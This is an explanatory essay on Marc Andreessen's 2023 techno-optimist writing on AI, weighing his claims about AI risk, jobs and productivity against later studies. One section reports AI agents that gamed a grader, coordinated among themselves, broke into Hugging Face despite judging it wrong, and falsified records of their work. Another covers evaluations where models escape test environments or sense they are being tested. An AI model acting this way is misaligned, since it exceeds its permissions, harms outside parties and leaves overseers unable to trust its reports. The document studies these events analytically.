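# Marc Andreessen's Substack and his techno-optimist essays on AI

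## What is Marc Andreessen's Substack, and who read its essays on AI?

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist and former programmer born in 1971, has argued for many years that new technology does far more good than harm. In 2023 he applied that argument to artificial intelligence in a free newsletter on Substack, a platform for emailing posts to subscribers, and on the website of his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz.

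Andreessen makes his case in three texts. *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* (March 2023, "the March essay") argues that AI cannot put large numbers of people out of work because regulation already shuts it out of most of the economy. *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023, "the June essay") addresses the common fears about AI one at a time and ends with a plan. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023, "the Manifesto") extends the argument from AI to technology in general and gives the outlook its name. Techno-optimism is the view that technology, developed in free markets, is the main source of human welfare and that people should speed up its development.

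### Andreessen before the Substack

While Andreessen was a student at the University of Illinois, he and Eric Bina wrote Mosaic, a 1993 web browser that could show pictures within a page and that brought the web to people without technical training. He then co-founded Netscape, whose browser was the first to succeed commercially, and later the software company Opsware. In 2009 he and his Opsware partner Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz, usually called a16z for the 16 letters between the a and the z.

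Andreessen has written in bursts. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2023 that his first blog, under the name pmarca, ran from 2007 to 2009. Then he started his firm, a16z, which he compared to having a new baby. It took up all his time, and he took the blog down. By the time a16z reissued the most popular posts in 2015, in *The Pmarca Blog Archive Is Back… as an Ebook*, he had moved to "tweetstorms", long arguments in strings of short posts on Twitter.

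Two later essays reached readers well beyond the technology industry. "Why Software Is Eating the World", which the Wall Street Journal ran in 2011, predicted that software companies would take over large parts of the economy. "It's Time to Build", from April 2020, attacked Western institutions for their failures in the pandemic. Andreessen later said New York City had prompted the essay by running out of protective gear and asking people to drop off rain ponchos at hospitals. He was speaking to Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, in *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, from June 2023. Thompson, who told his readers that he generally agreed with Andreessen about AI, ranked the June essay with those two as the "seminal" pieces of Andreessen's career.

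Andreessen's firm, a16z, has a stake in Substack. In *Investing in Substack*, Chen (2019) announced that a16z was leading the company's Series A, an early round of venture funding, and that he would join its board. This tie matters a little when judging praise of the newsletter. The notes for *Marc Andreessen on the front foot*, a podcast episode published by Substack co-founder Chris Best, include both the claim that readers would "be insane not to subscribe" to Andreessen's Substack and a mention that a16z was an early backer of the company.

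### What the Substack carried, and when it went quiet

The newsletter was running by the first weekend of March 2023. On 5 March, Mollman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen*, a Fortune article, that Andreessen had laid out his thoughts on AI and jobs "in his newsletter this weekend". It had probably started recently. When Patel asked him around February whether he would ever restart his blog, Andreessen said only that he wrote intermittently and liked to try new formats.

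Reletter, a directory of newsletters, lists 14 free posts and reproduces Andreessen's description of the newsletter, which begins, "My personal Substack. Personal views only. Actually, not even personal views." The most recent posts listed are the Manifesto, a piece about Mark Zuckerberg's martial-arts training and Elon Musk's challenge to a cage fight, and the June essay. If the count and the list date from the same day, 11 posts came before the June essay and two came after it. The directory wrongly gives the newsletter's frequency as "daily"; the 14 posts span more than seven months.

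That pattern fits the Stratechery interview, in which Thompson remarked that the Substack "didn't seem to last too long" and Andreessen agreed. Andreessen said he comes and goes because he experiments with ways of reaching people and has never settled on one. He also said he has to "line up the phases of the moon" before he can say what he thinks, because regulators oversee his firm and other people depend on it.

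The Substack was busy in the spring of 2023, slowed sharply by the summer, and carried its last major statement on AI in October. At least one more post followed, in which Andreessen and Horowitz tell the story of Mosaic and Netscape. Ingram (2025) discussed it in *How Marc Andreessen and I (and you) created the web*. The two had released that conversation on the a16z site in July 2024 as *Marc Andreessen on Building Netscape & the Birth of the Browser*. Reletter does not list the post among the Substack's recent ones, so the true total is probably at least 15 posts.

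The texts on AI did not all appear in the same places:

| Text | Date | On the Substack | On the a16z site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The March essay | 4–5 March 2023 | Yes | The June essay links to the Substack version |
| The June essay | 6 June 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| The Manifesto | 16 October 2023 | Yes | Yes |

The Manifesto was on both Andreessen's Substack and the firm's site from the start, though the press sometimes treats it as the firm's publication alone. The Substack copy is dated 16 October 2023, and Fortune (2023) reported the same day that he had published it in both places.

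Since then he has mostly made his case aloud. In April 2026 the firm reposted an interview from another show under the title *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a task, such as running code or using websites, whereas a chatbot only answers. Agents drew little attention when he wrote the 2023 essays. According to the firm's summary, he argued in the interview that AI utopians and doomers both expect the world to change faster than it will.

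### Why he wrote the June essay

OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within months AI was front-page news. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Many well-known researchers and executives signed it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety followed with a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included the heads of the leading AI companies.

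Both documents dealt with existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Until then, the idea had mostly been discussed by a small circle of philosophers and programmers, but now it was reaching legislators. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, placed the essay in the context of two developments of that period. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had testified before a Senate subcommittee in May and urged Congress to regulate AI, and the European Union was considering its proposed AI Act.

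Andreessen published a week after the extinction statement. He explained why to Thompson, partly in anger. His milder reason was that technology companies owe the public an account of what they are doing. He said AI was moving so fast that it surprised even him almost every day, and that the trade of explaining it to outsiders was "a little frayed".

His anger was about politics. He said people could hold whatever opinions they liked, but "the hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington, and it's arrived in Brussels", and demands for new laws had reached a point where he "couldn't just let that continue". He likened the mood to the early months of COVID, witch burnings and the rise of Nazism, as cases of fear driving out reason. Thompson suggested that a more cynical reader would see an investor defending his investments. Andreessen returned to the industry's duty to explain itself and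 did not address the point about his own money.

### What the June essay contains

The essay is nearly 7,000 words long and opens with the promise that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it". Before turning to any danger, Andreessen gives his reason. He writes that human intelligence improves almost everything in a person's life, from income and health to the ability to settle conflicts, and that it lifted humanity out of subsistence farming. He argues that AI can add to that intelligence, so people could do much better at anything they now do with their own minds.

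Andreessen then predicts that every child will have an infinitely patient AI tutor, and every adult an AI assistant that is also a coach and therapist. Scientists, artists and heads of government would each have an AI partner. He expects AI to speed up economic growth, advance medicine, bring a golden age in the arts, and even reduce deaths in war by helping commanders make better decisions. He concludes that developing AI is a moral obligation.

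If all this is true, the public alarm needs explaining, and he explains it as a moral panic of the kind that greeted electric light and the car. He then divides the people who call for AI rules into sincere reformers and firms that would profit from the rules, using an economist's label, "Baptists and bootleggers". After that come five fears, each with a section of its own:

| The fear | Andreessen's answer in brief |
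|---|---|
| AI will kill us all | No. It is a machine and does not want anything |
| AI will ruin our society | No. The people who want to control what AI may say are the greater threat |
| AI will take all our jobs | No. It will raise productivity, and with it demand, employment and wages |
| AI will cause crippling inequality | No. Its makers earn most by selling it cheaply to everyone |
| AI will help bad people do bad things | Yes. Existing laws, and AI used for defence, are the remedy |

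He then says that a worse danger than any of these is that China, rather than the United States and its allies, might win "global AI dominance". His closing plan is for large companies and startups to build AI as fast as they can, with no government protection for either, and for open-source AI to face no regulatory barriers. He also wants governments to work with private firms to use AI against crime, disease and other threats, and the West to set out to beat China. He ends by calling the engineers who build AI heroes, and says that he and his firm are thrilled to back as many of them as they can.

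The essay uses "alignment" in a way that can confuse a newcomer. Andreessen writes that people who fear AI will literally kill us speak of "AI safety", while people who worry about hate speech and misinformation speak of "AI alignment". Researchers, however, use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and the worry about extinction is largely a worry that alignment will fail. His second section, which attacks "alignment", is about censorship and hardly discusses this technical problem.

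### Who read it

The evidence that these texts were prominent is good. There is very little on how many people read them.

Fortune published four articles on Andreessen's June essay that month. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, covered it on the day it appeared. The next day, an article by Shin gave three reasons for Andreessen's enthusiasm, and another Fortune report (2023) focused on his comparison between guardrails for AI and the moderation of social media. The fourth article, also by Shin, covered the Stratechery interview. In October, the magazine counted 113 uses of "We believe" in the Manifesto.

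TIME put Andreessen on its 2023 list of influential people in AI and called the June essay "a sequel post of sorts" to his 2011 essay. It also noted how heavily he had invested in the future he described. The Free Press, an online news and opinion outlet, republished the June essay under the shorter title *AI Will Save the World*.

Podcasts brought the argument to people who may never have read the text. Ten days after publication, the firm's own show released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, in which a colleague at a16z interviews him. This was promotion, so it counts for less than interest from outsiders. One outsider, Jordan Harbinger, had Andreessen on his podcast and listed both the Substack and the June essay for listeners. Another, James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favour of faster growth, interviewed him about the Manifesto. Introducing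 the transcript, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis wrote that he had yet to find a word in the Manifesto he disagreed with.

The entrepreneur Immad Akhund recommended the March essay on Twitter on 4 March, and the author Tim Ferriss included it that September in a list of his favourite things of the year, according to the link-collecting site upcarta. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, filled the margins of the June essay with objections, page by page. In a note on the Manifesto's Substack page, Max Olson wrote that the text was very close to his own beliefs and wondered whether the ideology is "slowly moving toward religion status".

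Nearly all of these people work in technology or write about it. Andreessen seems to have expected such readers. In the June essay he tells "many of my readers" that they probably lean towards restricting AI, because they belong to the "American coastal elites" who work in the industry or report on it.

Reletter provides subscriber figures only to paying customers. Its free page lists the newsletter as 187th in Substack's official charts, without giving a date or specifying which chart. The rank cannot be converted into a subscriber count, and it provides no information about who read the June essay or the Manifesto on the a16z site.

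## Why did he say AI could not turn on people, and has that held up?

In the June essay, Andreessen calls AI "a computer program like any other", which people build, own and control. He argues that animals and humans fight because billions of years of evolution favoured those that fought well, but a language model did not evolve, so it has no drives and nothing to fight for. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "profound category error", a philosopher's term for attributing to something a property that things of its kind cannot have. He writes that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive", and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will.

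He then calls the position of people who fear AI unscientific, because they offer no hypothesis that a test could refute. When he asks them, "How do we know when we are getting into a danger zone?", he says, they usually answer that he can't prove it won't happen. Since some of them also want drastic measures, up to air strikes on data centres, he thinks it fair to question their motives. He says that some people who build AI advertise their own importance by confessing to its dangers, that other people are paid to worry, and that "AI risk" as a whole has become a cult.

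### The case at its best

Andreessen's strongest argument is the one from evolution, and he made it better aloud than in print. In the Stratechery interview later that month, Ben Thompson asked why AI would not do to humans what humans did to chimpanzees, which now live in zoos. Andreessen replied that humans and chimpanzees both came out of a long fight for survival, while machines did not. A machine "has what we design into it", and nobody has designed in a drive for conquest. This is a good answer to one common fear, that AI will seek conquest as human empires did.

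Thompson then raised the risk of accidents. In the paperclip thought experiment, someone tells a very capable AI to make paperclips and it turns everything into paperclips, including people, without any malice. Andreessen said this was contradictory because the AI has to be clever enough to escape every control but stupid enough to think that only paperclips matter. Safety researchers deny the contradiction because a system's aim and its ability to achieve it can vary independently, which they call orthogonality. Andreessen called this a sleight of hand and claimed that today's chatbots disprove it. Anyone can have a moral argument with them, he said, and they are good at it, so a far cleverer system would also be capable of moral reasoning.

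Thompson then asked whether Andreessen was relying on orthogonality himself, since the AI he described would be smarter than people yet have no will. Andreessen did not really answer, and compared orthogonality to Marxist talk of false consciousness.

Some readers made a stronger case for Andreessen. When Dwarkesh Patel published a reply to the June essay, one reader objected that Patel had assumed an AI more powerful than any human, while Andreessen had written only about adding to human intelligence. Another wrote that imagining a runaway program is no evidence that anyone could build one. On this view, governments regulate viruses and nuclear bombs because everyone can see that those get out of hand, but they do not regulate lasers on the chance that somebody makes one that burns through the earth's core. This demand for evidence was reasonable in the summer of 2023, but the argument has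 to be revised if the evidence changes.

### Goals without life

Patel agreed with much of the essay. He thought that people exaggerate the dangers of AI misinformation and inequality, that careless regulation would probably do more harm than good, and that it would be bad for China to pull ahead. But he complained that Andreessen offered aphorisms instead of arguments on the central question, whether people can keep control of very capable systems. Building and owning a thing does not determine how it will behave. Patel pointed out that the scientists who built the Chernobyl power plant did not want it to melt down.

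"It is math" has the same weakness. It describes what an AI consists of and leaves open what it will do.

A chess program shows the gap in the argument. It searches possible moves and picks the one that leads to the best position it can force against the opponent's best replies. If the opponent blocks one route to checkmate, it finds another. A program that has learned only by playing against itself will protect its queen, even though nobody programmed it to value queens, because it wins less often without one. The program feels nothing and is no more alive than a toaster, but anyone who plays against it as if it had no goal will lose.

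"Wanting" can mean feeling a desire or reliably choosing actions that bring about some result. Andreessen's point about life concerns felt desire, but the danger that researchers worry about requires only the second kind of wanting. The chess program doesn't prove the pessimists right, because its goal is limited to the game and it has no representation of being switched off.

The way language models are built weakens Andreessen's case. Engineers choose a measure of success instead of writing a model's behaviour line by line, and a training process adjusts billions of numbers until the model scores well. Behaviours that raise the score tend to stay, including ones nobody asked for, so the phrase "what we design into it" overstates how much of a model's behaviour is designed.

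Alan Jacobs pointed out a related inconsistency in his margin notes. Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" and says it gives each child "the machine version of infinite love", but treats it as only code when someone suggests that it might be dangerous. Jacobs called this a bait-and-switch and predicted, correctly, that the essay would never explain how a machine could have every human virtue and no vice. Andreessen could answer that he means AI behaves compassionately, not that it feels compassion, but by the same standard an AI could have a goal just by behaving as if it had one.

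### The cult and the "thought police"

Andreessen argues that worry about AI is a cult by quoting Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming event that will transform society and that a devout group will bring about or survive, with AI terms added in square brackets. The definition fits well, but it fits his own essay about as well, since he writes there that machines might take over all existing work and lift everyone into a "material utopia". Thompson made a similar point in the Stratechery interview. After Andreessen sided with people who distrust sweeping predictions, Thompson asked whether he was rather unconstrained himself about the benefits.

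A belief can be true even if its believers behave oddly. Andreessen partly concedes this when he says that the sincere reformers are sometimes right. Jacobs, who sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, still objected that calling people cultists doesn't answer whether it will. He added that Andreessen treated Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who made the remark about air strikes, as typical of AI's critics, when Yudkowsky is among the most extreme.

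Andreessen also distrusts the safety movement because of his years close to social media. He grants that every platform must ban some things, such as child pornography and incitement to violence. But he says that once a system for banning content exists, officials and activists always demand more bans, and that the slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He thinks the same people are now turning to AI in the name of "alignment" with human values, and he asks whose values they mean. He argues that the question matters more for AI than it did for Twitter, because AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". He therefore urges readers not to let the "thought police" suppress it.

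"Whose values?" is a good question, and technical work does not settle it. Andreessen's evidence is thinner. Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, noted that Andreessen gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far. Jacobs doubted that the people worried about AI were the same people who wanted speech codes, and remarked that Yudkowsky is hardly "woke". He also noticed that Andreessen dismisses "harm" as hopelessly vague but treats "helpful" as if its meaning were clear.

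Patel's more basic objection was that Andreessen had confused misalignment with content moderation. A company that removes every restriction on what its model may say still has to get the model to do its assigned job without interfering with other people's computers. That problem becomes more pressing if AI becomes the control layer for everything.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of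 their actions. The transcripts include the reasoning that the agents wrote before acting, so words like "believed" below refer to that text and imply nothing about feelings.

On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skill, intending each to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because of an oversight by the test's makers, and agents stuck with those began looking for a way to fool the marking software. While doing so, they noticed traces of one another. One agent started a message board, which about 1,200 eventually joined. Some agents became coordinators and handed out work. Others ruined their own chance of passing to learn something useful to the rest, occasionally under pressure from another agent.

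Within hours the agents had a general way of producing the right answers. But they believed the marker would also check how they had got them, a check OpenAI had never switched on. They went looking for records of other runs to find out how the marking worked, and the search led them into Hugging Face. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part in the attack.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because it seemed useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". This counts against Andreessen's reply to the paperclip problem. He was right that language models can reason about morality, but these agents correctly concluded that the attack was wrong and still took part.

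The investigators also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified record of what the agent had done. The falsifications were small, and when the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was always to trick the automatic grader, not a human.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents misbehaving, Defense One (2026) reported. She also told Axios that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). OpenAI has disclosed that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that they compromised more of its own systems after 13 July.

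For several days, hundreds of agents did something that nobody had asked for, although people had built them, owned them and could switch them off. "Controlled by people" does not describe this well. People regained control partly by luck. A large share of the runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut the agents out the next day.

*Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues instead that OpenAI had simply failed to restrict its agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server, and that alarmed commentators accepted a story that flatters the industry's products. Higgins is right about the restrictions, and Andreessen could fairly make the same point, since people set the test, made mistakes in some of the tasks and left the agents a way out. But Higgins also denies that the agents were "hacking",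 and the transcripts are evidence against that. The missing restrictions explain how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them did so after writing that they shouldn't.

The episode leaves just as much unproven. The agents were trying to get a test score. The investigators do not describe any wish to hurt people, and agents that sacrifice their own runs do not seem intent on survival. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the scope of the inquiry, which excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted that OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to examine only a short period. The incident does not make human extinction likely, but it does refute the flat statement that AI "doesn't have goals", in the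 only sense of "goals" that matters for safety.

Andreessen had told Thompson in the Stratechery interview that he would change his mind if an AI "starts to do incredibly devious things that it has decided to do". Faking records to fool a marker and breaking into another company to study the marking scheme would seem to qualify. But his examples, an AI that builds its own chip factories and one that hires a hitman to kill him, set a much higher bar, and the events of July 2026 came nowhere near it.

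OpenAI tightened its controls. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In November it said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Andreessen could claim this as a success for his method, in which engineers build a thing, test it, and then "figure out the containment methods for the risk", as he told Thompson. But researchers told Axios that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

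### Looking for the danger zone

Andreessen's demand for a test was the most useful thing in this part of his essay. Much of the writing on AI risk before 2023 was philosophy, and he told Thompson he had found no testable hypotheses in it and "not even metrics". Nobody can run an experiment on extinction, but researchers can test for the steps that would have to come first. They now measure whether a system can work for long stretches without help, whether it goes beyond its instructions, and whether it covers its tracks.

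METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons on its mostly software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months. Governments and companies can use the time horizon to judge how much an agent could do unsupervised, but it doesn't measure what the agent is inclined to do.

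Developers test their own models' inclinations and publish risk reports. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Part of the evidence came from a test environment that Anthropic had deliberately made easy to escape. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside that environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. This is very close to what Andreessen was asking for, because the test could have produced a bad result and did so for the older model.

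But models can often tell when they are being tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in actual use, which makes a low score hard to interpret. The July agents went further and planned around a check that they only imagined. Measurements also can't set the boundary of a danger zone by themselves, because someone has to decide how long a horizon is too long, or how many escapes are too many. His question therefore has only a partial answer, though it had none when he asked it.

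### What he has said since

Andreessen now talks about agents often and enthusiastically. a16z's summary of his April 2026 interview lists coding agents and self-improvement among the breakthroughs he discussed. *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026) covers public fears of automation and surveillance, and according to the firm's summary he still expects AI's long-term effect to be "overwhelmingly positive". He described it there as "cognitive augmentation", much the same idea as in 2023. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted him on programmers who cannot bear to go to bed because they would have to leave their "20 AI coding agents". In these remarks, he treats agents as tools that make their owners more productive.

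*'We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (Hale, 2026) reports Andreessen's claim on Joe Rogan's podcast that AI had already reached artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level ability across the board. That claim makes it harder to defend him, as a reader could in 2023, by saying that he had never predicted anything beyond a helper for human minds. Andreessen himself seems to see no tension. If human-level AI arrived early in 2026 without killing anyone, he may well count that in his favour.

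All these interviews came before the Hugging Face break-in. He does not appear to have commented publicly on it or withdrawn his comparison of AI to a toaster.

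## Has AI changed jobs, inequality and crime as he predicted?

Andreessen's economic predictions are easier to check than his claims about what AI wants, because governments measure jobs, wages and prices every month. He gave two reasons, three months apart, for expecting people to keep their jobs. These reasons conflict, because one depends on AI spreading through the economy and the other on it being unable to.

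### The March argument and the June argument

In *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, Andreessen leaves the usual economic argument for later and relies on a chart of inflation-adjusted prices in a dozen sectors. He says prices have fallen where technology can compete freely and soared in education, health care and housing, where licensing, cartels and government control keep it out. He predicts that a wall-sized television will cost $100 and a four-year degree $1 million. Because the expensive sectors take a growing share of spending, he expects them to become 99% of the economy, leaving AI almost nowhere to replace workers. "AI is already illegal for most of the economy", he writes, and he concludes that it cannot raise overall unemployment even if the Luddites are right this time. He reposted the essay on X in January 2025.

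The price pattern is real, but the economist William Baumol explained much of it in the 1960s without mentioning regulation. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in 1800, and musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive. Teaching and nursing become more expensive for similar reasons.

Regulation has not kept AI out, either. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), lists finance, one of the most heavily regulated industries, among the early adopters. It also covers trials of AI tools that write doctors' notes. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, said hospitals now want more radiologists because AI lets each of them handle more scans. In his example, demand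 for workers in a regulated sector rose because hospitals adopted AI, not because regulation kept it out.

It fits the case Andreessen made in June. He says people who fear for jobs commit the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. He argues that technology lets firms make more with less, so prices fall, and customers spend what they save on other things, which creates jobs making them. Wages also rise, in his account, because employers compete for workers whose tools have made them more productive.

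The two arguments are consistent if each is a fallback for the other: either the rules keep AI out and nobody loses a job, or they let it in and a boom makes up for the losses. But they conflict as forecasts, because the boom he described in June requires AI to spread "throughout the economy", which he had ruled out in March. They face a bigger problem if AI transforms unregulated office work while hospitals, universities and housebuilding stay as they are. People would save money on software and spend more on rent and tuition. If regulation stopped those sectors from growing, the extra spending would push up prices instead of creating jobs, and licensing would keep a redundant copywriter from moving quickly into nursing.

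### A worked example

Whether a single industry gains or loses workers depends on how much more its customers buy when prices fall. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is constant, halving the price multiplies the quantity sold by 2^*e*.

If productivity doubles in an industry where wages are the only cost, wages stay the same and competition halves the price, the quantity sold changes by a factor of 2^*e*. Each worker produces twice as much, so the number of workers changes by a factor of 2^*e* ÷ 2, or 2^(*e*−1).

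| Elasticity (*e*) | Quantity sold | Workers employed | Customers' total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% | down 29% |
| 1 | up 100% | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | up 183% | up 41% | up 41% |

Farming is the classic case of low elasticity, since people don't eat twice as much when food is cheap. The result also depends on competition. If a monopolist kept the price where it was, sales would not grow and the industry would need half as many workers.

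The first row shows the sound part of Andreessen's argument. Customers spend 29% less on the product, and their savings equal what the workers who lost their jobs used to earn. If customers spend those savings on things that other people make for similar pay, as many jobs are created as were lost.

That can take years, and the new jobs may go to different people in different towns. Alan Jacobs, in his margin notes, agreed with much of this part of the essay but objected to the claim that technology never destroys jobs. Few people tend looms now, for example. He thought Andreessen should have said that technology makes other jobs possible, and that Andreessen avoided saying so because someone would then ask whether the new jobs are as satisfying.

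### If machines could do everything

Andreessen then imagines machines replacing all existing human labour. He says prices would fall to "virtually zero", demand would explode, and entrepreneurs would hire as many people and as much AI as they could. If AI took over the new jobs too, he argues, the cycle would repeat.

Andreessen is right that there would always be more to do, but someone has to pay people properly for doing it. Suppose AI can do an hour of a person's work equally well for $1. An employer who can buy the AI won't pay a person more than $1 for that hour. People could still find work, and if computing power were scarce, firms would save it for their most valuable tasks, which would raise its price and the cap on wages. But Andreessen assumes abundance, and if everything becomes almost free because AI does, the cap falls almost to zero. A dollar would then buy far more of whatever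 AI makes, but it wouldn't buy any more land.

His own theory of wages leads to the same result. He says pay follows marginal productivity, the value that one more worker adds. A better tool raises that value, but a machine that can do the whole job for $1 lowers it to $1, because that is all the employer saves by hiring a person.

People would keep some jobs because customers specifically want a human, as they may with a priest or a live singer. The economist Anton Korinek doubts that such jobs would be enough to sustain the economy. He told the New York Times that if the attempt to build artificial general intelligence succeeds, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". In May, Fortune (2026) quoted him as a critic of a16z, which was still arguing that predictions of an AI jobs apocalypse are bad economics.

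### What has happened to jobs

By the autumn of 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States. SIEPR's review sorts workers into five groups by how much of their work AI could do. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 points in the least exposed, which looks like a general weakening of the job market. In Census data, only 5% of firms report any effect of AI on their headcount, and as many of those report gains as losses.

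*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford study of monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, finds weaker employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Its August 2026 revision covers millions of workers up to June. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of less exposed people of the same age. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

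The 19% gap mostly reflects firms hiring fewer young people, and does not mean that AI cost 19% of them their jobs. The declines are in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the results descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller difference than ADP's records do. Interest rates are another possible cause, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. But the gap persists after the team allows for interest rates and remote work, and it has widened steadily since August 2025, long after the rate rises ended.

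Other economists did not find the same damage in the official household survey. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among new graduates in June, July and August 2026 had not risen significantly relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. They still found no significant rise when they included graduates who want a job but aren't actively looking.

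Both results could be true. Fairlie and Wu count graduates without work, whatever their field, so someone who wanted to be a programmer but now manages a shop isn't in their count, yet widens the gap in the payroll data. A household survey also covers far fewer young graduates than payroll data, so it could miss a modest effect.

The most encouraging study for Andreessen, *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), covers 41 countries. It uses 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records to examine the foreign branches of companies that adopt AI. These branches end up with a smaller share of junior staff than similar branches elsewhere, mainly because they add senior staff, and there are signs of modest growth overall. Andreessen predicts this sort of growth in his June essay but never mentions that beginners might benefit less from it.

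His prediction that wages would rise has less support. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations that use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. The worst-paid quarter of workers lost more, while top earners had no significant loss. The Stanford team found nearly the reverse, with fewer jobs for young workers and little change in base pay. Until someone reconciles the two results, neither is strong evidence about wages, but neither shows the rise that Andreessen promised.

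In March 2026 Andreessen said that companies blaming AI for staff cuts were using it as an excuse to remove people they should never have hired, and that until December 2025 AI was "not actually good enough to do any of the jobs" they were cutting. Many economists share some of that scepticism. But if he is right, the calm labour market of 2023 to 2025 is no evidence for his theory, because AI was not yet capable enough to test it.

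### Productivity and prices

The June argument requires AI to first raise productivity a great deal. AI clearly helps with particular tasks. In one large call centre, an AI assistant raised the number of problems staff solved per hour by 15% on average and by 30% among novices, according to SIEPR's review. Economists disagree about whether AI has had a visible effect on productivity across the whole economy.

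Brynjolfsson announced a productivity take-off in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that his evidence was a revision that cut US job gains for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If output holds up while employers add fewer workers, output per worker rises. Torsten Slok, of the Apollo study, saw no sign of AI in the same statistics. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also saw no sign of it in the aggregate data at first, but changed his mind in March.

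Economists in the Federal Reserve system are less optimistic. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, attribute most of the pickup to a few industries and find that AI adoption explains little of it. One reason may be that firms have only begun to use AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that AI use was widespread but limited in depth, and that measured gains were smaller than the executives believed.

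So far AI has affected the economy mainly through spending on building it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the effects of the data-centre boom. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in November that the construction and equipment had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because roughly three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. Including the effect of higher share prices, the gain is about 0.6%, and unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the calculation.

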